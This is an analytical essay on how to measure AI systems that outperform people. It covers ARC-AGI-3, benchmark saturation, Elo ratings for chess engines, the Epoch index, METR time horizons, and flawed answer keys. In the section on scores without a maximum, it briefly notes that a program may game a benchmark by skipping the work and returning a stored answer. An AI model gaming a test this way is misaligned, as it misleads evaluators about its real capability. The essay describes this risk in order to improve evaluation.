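People also had less reason than models to save moves. A participant who had 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each solution had good reason to try a key and see what happened. A model can think at length before every action, and that time doesn't affect its score. Astra's lead in moves therefore doesn't mean that it learned in less time. However, models are at a disadvantage in one respect, because the foundation stops a model that uses five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible, since such a level would score less than 4% anyway, but a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt the later levels, which count for more.

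It is harder to ensure that people and models are equally prepared. The participants were new to these games. The semi-private games are unlike the public ones by design, but a developer can still train a model on many similar puzzles. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used still grids instead of games. One clue was that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour numbering, which the prompt didn't mention. A good score on secret games shows that a model can handle games it hasn't seen, but it doesn't show how much the model has practised on similar ones.

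A closer comparison would give people and models the same pictures, time limit and notes, reward both for using few moves, and count the people who fail.

### The December results and ARC-AGI-4

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. The leaderboard doesn't list the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the Provider Adapter, since the model scored 81.2% with the Standard harness.

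| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the Provider Adapter, the benchmark is close to saturated. The four models score within 2.5 points of each other, and the foundation's policy is to run each test only once, so chance may explain some of the gaps. With the Standard harness, their scores still span 31 points and a different model comes first. But those differences partly reflect how well the models manage with notes alone, which matters less to customers who can use the developers' own memory features.

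Competition entries must run offline, and winners must publish their solutions. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts for each game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves the $700,000 Grand Prize for a score of 100%, and nobody has won it.

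The foundation says that a full score does not prove AGI, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. Counting moves worked for ARC-AGI-3 because every level has a fixed winning state, so a person and a machine that reach it have done the same thing. Two inventions may have little in common, so a human baseline for ARC-AGI-4 will need another way to decide which is better.

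## How can a benchmark separate systems that are all above the human level?

The leading models are nearly tied on ARC-AGI-3 when they use their developers' own memory features, and the human baseline doesn't help rank them. Many other benchmarks have similar near-ties. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-only language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the five best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably.

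### Saturation without a human baseline

Akhtar and colleagues count a statistical tie among the top models as saturation only if their scores are near the benchmark's apparent ceiling. They call a tie at a low score stagnation, because a new type of model may break it. Their index can't distinguish the two cases because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

The definition leaves out human baselines, partly because many are missing or inconsistent and partly because a benchmark can still rank models that all outperform people.

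The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in their scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of items. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. The uncertainty is about 10 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, so the test is highly saturated.

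A standard calculation would divide by n instead of √n. The uncertainty would then be 2.3 points and the index 0.05, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root so that a few very large test sets wouldn't dominate their results. Both methods rank the 60 benchmarks in much the same order, but they put only 18% of them in the same band out of the study's five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

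Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and benchmarks with more items were less saturated than smaller ones. The result for size is partly built into the saturation formula, because a larger n shrinks the uncertainty, but more items also make smaller differences between systems visible. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did generating items from templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable only because they were younger. Keeping the test items secret didn't help either, but this evidence is weak because the sample had only four private benchmarks.

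### Why easy items stop helping

A simple model from educational testing shows why more items help and why harder ones help more. It gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty, on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a system's ability equals an item's difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The amount an item reveals about the system's ability, called the item's information, is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. Information is largest when P is 50%, because the outcome is then most uncertain.

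| Item's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the system's level | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 unit below | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 units below | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 4 units below | 98.2% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

A test made of items four units too easy needs about fourteen times as many items to measure a system as precisely as a test at the system's level. Compare the system in the table with another that is one unit better. On 100 items at the weaker system's level, they get about 50 and 73 right. On 100 items four units below it, they get 98.2 and 99.3 right on average. Lucky guesses and mistakes in the answer key can easily hide a difference of about one item in a hundred.

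Items that are too hard are just as uninformative. When items are four units above a system's level, it gets 1.8% of them right, and P(1 − P) is again 0.018. The low launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam were therefore a poor basis for ranking the models available then.

The formula doesn't include human ability, so a test can rank systems that are far better than people if it has items those systems get right about half the time. People may be unable to write such items, as in the lecturer's case, but in a game the difficulty comes from the opponent.

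### Ratings from wins and losses

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. Elo ratings, which chess federations use, put it in different units:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If A is rated 3600 and B is rated 3500, A's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. Over 100 games A should get about 64 points, for example from 30 wins, 68 draws and 2 losses. If A gets only 60, the result suggests a lead of 400 × log₁₀(60 ÷ 40), or about 70 rating points, instead of 100.

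One unit of ability in the earlier formula equals about 174 Elo points. Beating an opponent rated 700 points lower is therefore about as informative as correctly answering an item whose difficulty is four units below the system's ability.

Pairwise ratings need no answer key or human baseline, and the opponents improve along with the field. But they measure only differences. If every player's rating rose by 1,000 points, the formula would predict exactly the same results. Something must also decide who won. The rules do this in chess, while for chatbots the winner often depends on the votes of people or other models. (Researchers also fit this kind of model to contests in which AI systems criticise each other's answers.)

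### Chess engines since the 1980s

Chess engines have the longest record of measurement above the human level. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, the Swedish SSDF rating list goes back to the 1980s, and two other large lists, CCRL and CEGT, began in 2005. Engines are now so much stronger than people that they are the standard for judging human moves.

Testers at first tried to keep engine ratings in line with human ones. According to a history of these corrections in *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a forum discussion among engine testers, the SSDF lowered its whole list every year from 1985 to 1989 and by another 100 points in 2000, for a total of about 280 points. Today's lists are only loosely linked to human play. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* says that engine ratings come purely from games between computers.

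The highest human rating in Regan, *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The engine Stockfish 17.1 is rated about 3600 on CCRL's list for rapid games, almost 3800 on its list for faster games, and 4081 on a third list for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. If Carlsen's rating were on the same scale, he could expect to score 1.6 points in 100 games against an engine rated 3600 and 0.1 points against one rated 4081. These expected scores are hypothetical because Carlsen has no games in any of these rating pools.

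De Billoëz concluded that at least one of the two standard-chess ratings must be wrong. John Kominek, another tester, replied that both can be right because the lists are separate pools with no games between them. Engines make more mistakes in fast games, which widens the rating gaps.

Ratings also depend on how they are calculated. From 2006 to 2021, the top rating rose by 585 points on the CCRL list and 778 on the CEGT list, which use different programs to compute ratings. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that the two lists differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines that play like strong amateurs.

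Within a pool, ratings are reliable only if enough games link its members. In an experiment by Kominek, many engines played each other with small amounts of computing, but with large amounts, each version of Stockfish played only copies of itself that had more or less computing. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000, with version 10 slightly ahead, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. When Kominek later had versions 10 and 11 play each other with a large amount of computing, version 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475. The ratings had put the two versions in the wrong order because no games at that level linked them.

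Even a large, well-connected pool may not separate the leaders. In December 2025, the Chess960 list drew on 800,876 games by 558 programs. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) rated the engine Torch first at 4090 and Stockfish second at 4081, each with a margin of error of 10 points. Torch's nine-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51.3% and could be due to chance.

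### What draws do to a rating

Elo ratings have no maximum, but draws can limit the gap between two players. Kominek noticed that newer versions of Stockfish could always secure a draw in some of his test games. If a weaker engine can draw 60% of its games against any opponent, even a perfect opponent that wins the rest scores only 70%. The perfect opponent's rating lead then can't exceed 400 × log₁₀(70 ÷ 30), or 147 points. If 90% of games are certain draws, the limit is 35 points.

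CCRL and CEGT start their games from balanced openings. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, says in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that the top engines therefore draw often and their ratings are compressed.

TCEC, a long-running chess engine championship, chooses openings that favour one side. Its organisers say that otherwise the draw rate between closely matched top engines would approach 90%. They worry about a 100-game final with 95 draws and a 3–2 result in the rest. Five decisive games always produce a winner, even between equal engines, so such a result would be weak evidence of which was better.

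Chess engines measure an advantage in pawns, and White has an edge of 0.15 to 0.20 in the normal starting position. In the August 2025 final between Stockfish and Lc0 (also called Leela), most openings gave one side an advantage of 0.90 to 1.10, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). These openings are on the border between a win and a draw, which makes them the chess equivalent of test questions at the system's level. Each engine plays both sides of every opening, so a slightly stronger one may win from the better side and draw from the worse.

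An earlier final shows how much the openings matter. Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the organisers had arranged the openings from least to most unbalanced. After 70 games, Stockfish and Leela had five wins each. In the last 30 games, Stockfish won nine and Leela won three, and the share of decisive games rose from 14% to 40%. If two engines were equally likely to win each decisive game, they would split twelve of them at least this unevenly about one time in seven. The split alone is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the engines, but Stockfish had also pulled away late in the previous season's final.

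Using unbalanced openings changes what the contest measures. TCEC's organisers admit that few engines would reach most of these positions by choice, but they consider this a good test of all-round strength. The results only indirectly show which engine plays better from the normal starting position, and a 50-point lead with unbalanced openings isn't equivalent to the same lead with balanced ones.

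### Joining many tests into one scale

Most AI tasks have no opponent, and each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty. A single scale can cover a wider range if it joins easy tests to hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks in this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which treats a whole benchmark much like a single item:

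expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each AI model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so that scores rise quickly from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases. A program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. X is 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard test's difficulty, so the tests are 3.6 units apart. Model Y has taken only the hard test and scored 60%, which puts it 0.4 units above that test's difficulty and 4.0 units above the easy test's. The formula predicts that Y would score about 98% on the easy test.

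The comparison depends entirely on X, the model that took both tests. If no model had taken both, their scores could not be put on the same scale. If X had seen the easy questions during training, the estimated difference in difficulty between the tests would be too large. In real data, many models have taken more than one test, but many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and they excluded models with three or fewer scores.

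Epoch AI fixed the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. In its explanation of the index, Epoch says a value means nothing on its own, there is no maximum, and old values may shift slightly as new results come in.

A joined scale can rank systems above the human level only while some of its tests still separate them. If a model scored 100% on every test, the data would show only that it was more capable than the tests could measure. The scale is also least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

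Two models with the same index value can also be quite different to use, because a single number doesn't show their relative strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

The index agrees well with other measures. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the index and a measure based on different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, used the index for its main analysis, and its leading result had the same direction on two other scales, one of them based on Elo ratings. This is good evidence that the index captures broad differences between weak and strong models, but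 two measures can correlate highly across such a wide range and still rank the top five models differently.

Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting a gap in capability by comparing it with a familiar one. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini was about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 was. A gap can also be expressed as months of progress. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equalled roughly four months of progress. Ho and colleagues also found that capability tracks the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, fairly closely. This gives the capability score a more concrete meaning, but it reintroduces human performance as a reference point, because time horizons are measured in human working time.

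### Rating the items first

An Elo rating or an Epoch index value depends partly on which other systems and tests are in the calculation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by deciding how demanding each item is before looking at any system's answers.

Eighteen scales rate the demands of a task, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the amount of work involved. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has descriptions and examples for levels up to "5+". OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

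A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only items whose demands on every other scale are no higher than that level. On 3,785 science items, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If the test contained hundreds of copies of its 699 hardest items, accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

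Unlike a single overall score, these scores also help explain failures. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third is more than sufficient.

ADELE requires researchers to choose the abilities in advance. *ADELE technical blog* presents this as an advantage, because abilities extracted from test results can change as new models arrive. But if the 18 scales miss an important ability, adding more test items won't reveal it.

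The scales have no upper limit in principle, and Zhou and colleagues say that items at level 7 or 8 could be added for stronger systems, but the published version groups everything from level 5 upwards as "5+". Someone would have to describe the higher levels and recognise which items belong there, which is hard if nobody can solve the items. If a system succeeds on most of the level-5 items, its success rate never drops to 50% within the test, so its ability has to be estimated by extrapolation.

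### Scores without a maximum

A benchmark can use tasks that have no fixed best result, such as making a program run faster or a simulated business earn more. A perfect score on such a task is often unknown, and evaluators can measure the outcome even if nobody understands how the system achieved it. ARC-AGI-3 could have worked similarly if it hadn't capped scores.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for research and development in computer science, compares AI agents' code with a human reference solution. Its index depends on which of a task's measures an agent beats the reference on, and by what margin. The margin shows how far a failed attempt fell short of the reference and how far a successful one exceeded it.

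The index puts agents and tasks on one scale, with ten points for each unit in the earlier ability formula. An agent at the same point on the scale as a task has a 50% chance of passing it, an agent 10 points above the task has a 73% chance, and one 20 points above has an 88% chance. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the twelve ranked agents, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent passes a task by beating the human reference's code, and the index has no human level because that code can't beat itself.

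Combining open-ended scores is harder than counting correct answers. Suppose two systems each write four programs, and the table shows how many times faster each program runs than the human version.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 26.5 | 5.3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

System A wins easily on the ordinary average because of one exceptional result, but System B wins on the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together. Both methods are valid, but which one a benchmark uses can decide the ranking.

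When scores have no maximum, exploiting a loophole can also raise them much further. A program that skips the work and returns a stored answer may be thousands of times faster, so the tests have to catch it. When the score is profit, a single lucky sale can determine the result of a run, so a fair comparison needs many runs. Speed also has a practical limit, since a program needs some time to read its input. As systems approach that limit, their scores bunch together again.

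### How much does a gap matter?

A chess engine with a 100-point Elo lead over another is expected to score 64% in a match between them. That lead is enough to decide a championship, but a club player checking a game with either engine will get advice far beyond their own level. A ten-point lead on the Epoch index doesn't show which extra tasks a model can do or whether a customer needs them.

Even when a benchmark measures seconds or dollars, which look easier to interpret, the value of an improvement depends on the user. A hobbyist won't notice if a program runs 5% faster, but a company that runs it all day on a thousand servers could do the same work with almost fifty fewer.

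## Can human working time measure systems that complete the longest timed tasks?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures them in human working time because everyone has some idea of what a programmer can do in an afternoon. It times skilled people on tasks, most of them in software. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Within a year, models were completing so many of the longest tasks that METR could no longer measure their horizons precisely.

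### How METR calculates a time horizon

People do the tasks first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the testers as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and they work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one tester 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours long.

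The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

This is the logistic formula from educational testing again, with the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. A program looks for the values of h and β that best fit the results. When a task's length equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for some system is h = 4 hours and β = 1.

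| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length every time, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

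*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* points out that this unevenness makes "80% success" ambiguous. Suppose a system always solves three quarters of the one-hour tasks and never solves the others. It reliably solves a typical one-hour task, but its chance of solving a randomly chosen one is 75%. One hour is therefore within its 80% horizon if the horizon is based on a typical task, which is roughly METR's reading, but beyond it if the horizon is based on a randomly chosen task.

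### Why the scale caught on

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. METR's own tasks range from questions that take seconds to a robot-control problem that takes about 30 hours. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A test with a pass mark might show only that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed.

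The scale also helps explain why models that beat people on many tests were of limited use in daily work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that in early 2025 the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, but were reliable only on those that take up to a few minutes.

People share METR's famous graph of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR interprets the graph more cautiously. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so their lengths are closer to the time a new hire or freelancer would need than to the time needed by someone who knows the project. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the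 real world at about two minutes.

### Running out of long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks still reduced the uncertainty, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

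METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, which came out in February, at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

As on other tests, easy tasks provide little information about strong systems. If β is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon solves 80% of four-hour tasks, and a system with a 32-hour horizon solves 89%. Only tasks that a system often fails can put an upper limit on its horizon, and the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. Saturated scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together near the top, but horizon estimates spread out because almost any large number fits the results.

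METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Twelve hours, or seven?

Near the end of the suite, the choice of method also matters more. METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 result in several ways.

| Method | 50% horizon |
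|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |

The second row is odd because extra successes lowered the model's horizon. Under the standard curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. If it fails a few, the program fits a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suspected a similar cause behind that figure, which is more than 800,000 years. Failures on long tasks lower the horizon instead. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet had a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours. That range had only six samples,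 most of them from cybersecurity contests.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. If METR has no successful human run for a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. By METR's analysis, 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours could well take 5 hours or 80. The longest listed tasks are more likely to be overestimates, since overestimating a task's length can put it at the top of the list.

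The alternative results all fall within the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. But most reasonable changes to the method lower the horizon, so the 12-hour estimate was probably somewhat high.

Even with perfect timing, human time would be an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

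### Testers who didn't finish

METR counts an AI system's failures but leaves out human failures when it calculates task lengths. Critics object that the human testers would have a fairly short horizon if METR scored them like a model. Suppose they finish 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Under METR's formula, their horizon would be two hours, the length at which they succeed half the time. A system with a four-hour horizon would therefore have done better than the people whose working times determined the task lengths.

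METR says it drops failed runs because testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. This is plausible, since someone who gives up on a freelance job after an evening might well finish it if it were their own project. Many ARC-AGI-3 players similarly stopped within minutes. A short horizon for the testers would therefore be weak evidence of what skilled people can do.

However, averaging only the successful times can make a task seem shorter than it is, because a tester who gives up after six hours would have needed longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. By contrast, METR says that top engineers would be faster than its testers, so timing them instead would shorten both the task times and the horizons.

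A time horizon thus relates a system's success rate to how long successful people take, not to how often people succeed. Opus 4.6's horizon doesn't show whether it was better or worse than a typical tester on 12-hour tasks.

Errors in human times affect the growth rate much less than the horizons themselves. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the time horizons take to double would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The growth rate is more vulnerable to errors that affect only the long tasks, most of which have estimated times. If those estimates are too high, recent models look too strong and progress seems faster than it is.

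### The cost of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to time people on longer tasks. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single run of a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. A well-funded organisation could afford that, but METR would also have to find experienced programmers who can spare a month, and several for each task because individual times vary so much. Some would fail, and METR would have paid for their attempts without getting a completion time.

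Models also improve while researchers build the tests. METR and Epoch AI worked together on MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that require a model to recreate existing software. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. METR staff said that models had partly saturated MirrorCode before it was finished, and its tasks were less representative than they had hoped. Rebuilding a program is unusually easy to check automatically, so success at it doesn't imply success at other work that takes people weeks.

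It is also unclear what a very long task should look like. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Most human projects that last months involve colleagues and changing goals, while METR's original tasks involve neither. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can do a three-year project with regular advice from a manager or without any, and METR has no tasks that would distinguish between these two abilities.

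### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra's January forecast, given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), was a median task length of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, called her forecasts too conservative in March.

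METR measured beyond the old limit by adding tasks with much longer estimated times. A time horizon of a working week is therefore less reliable than the one-hour horizons of early 2025, when people had done many of the tasks both shorter and longer than an hour.

The update also includes tasks that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

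In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he finds that the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap doesn't show that METR timed its tasks wrongly, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from the Epoch index and employees' requests can depend on context that the model lacks. The gap is better evidence against treating horizons on tidy software tasks as horizons for office work, which METR also warns against.

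### Replacing the stopwatch

The cheapest alternative to long human runs is to have a model estimate how long people would need, but nobody can check those estimates without some measured times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses model estimates for a set of machine-learning tasks, and its standard is a median AI researcher working without AI. METR, by contrast, allowed testers to use AI models on its hardest research tasks. As AI models improve, testers who use them will finish the same task faster, so a time horizon has to specify which tools people had.

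Researchers can also measure how much a model speeds people up. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This kind of study doesn't take longer with a stronger model, because the human working time is fixed. But the pilot covered only one task and didn't compare either model with people working without AI. The method will also stop working if a model can do the whole task by itself, because there will be almost no human time left to save.

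Epoch AI judged models on whether their work was good enough, without using time as a measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None met it, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Employers can easily understand this standard, but it works only while Epoch's staff can tell good work from bad.

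## What goes wrong when the system knows more than its graders?

Epoch's staff can reject a model's report because they know what a good report looks like. Once a system knows more than the people who write the answer key or grade the work, a better answer can get a lower score, and no one can tell from the score alone that this has happened.

### A thousand items with fifty wrong keys

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A flawless system disagrees with the key on those 50 and scores 95%. A weaker system correctly answers 925 of the 950 items where the key is right, and gives the key's wrong answer on 40 of the other 50. It scores 96.5%, although at most 935 of its answers are correct.

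A system can easily share an answer key's mistakes. It may have learned the same error from the same textbooks, or the key may have leaked into its training data. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe an item that asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement of a 2023 mathematics contest. Nobody can work this out without the contest papers, which the item doesn't include, but GPT-5 gave the expected answer. On the benchmark with 50 wrong keys, any score above 95% is a warning sign, because a system can only reach it by matching some of the wrong keys.

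As with the lecturer's coin-toss item, errors in the answer key matter most for strong systems. A system that gets 1% of the correctly keyed items wrong loses about 10 points through its own mistakes and up to 50 through errors in the key, so the key can account for five sixths of its apparent error rate.

With yes-or-no questions, a bad answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the key is right on 80 of 100 items. System X is right on those 80 and on 10 more, and System Y is right on all 100. On the 20 items where the key is wrong, every right answer is marked wrong, so X scores 90 and Y scores 80. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens if the systems correctly answer every item the key has right. They also tested a milder case on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using the answers of Llama 3 70B as the key.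 That model gets 79% of MMLU right, but scoring against its answers put the ten leading models badly out of order.

### What audits of answer keys have found

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Gemini Ultra's lead over the estimated human-expert score was much smaller, at 0.2 points.

GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 hard science questions, is cleaner. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed and sound solutions, marked seven of the questions as unreliable after experts rechecked them and disagreed with the question writers. Those disagreements don't prove that the answer keys are wrong, but if all seven are, a system that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%.

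Researchers can also use the models' own answers to find suspicious items. Models that do well on the rest of the test usually do well on a sound item too. If the best models fail an item that weaker ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a correlation of this kind to pick out 50 items at a time for experts to review. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the experts found keys that treated percentage growth as adding the same amount every year.

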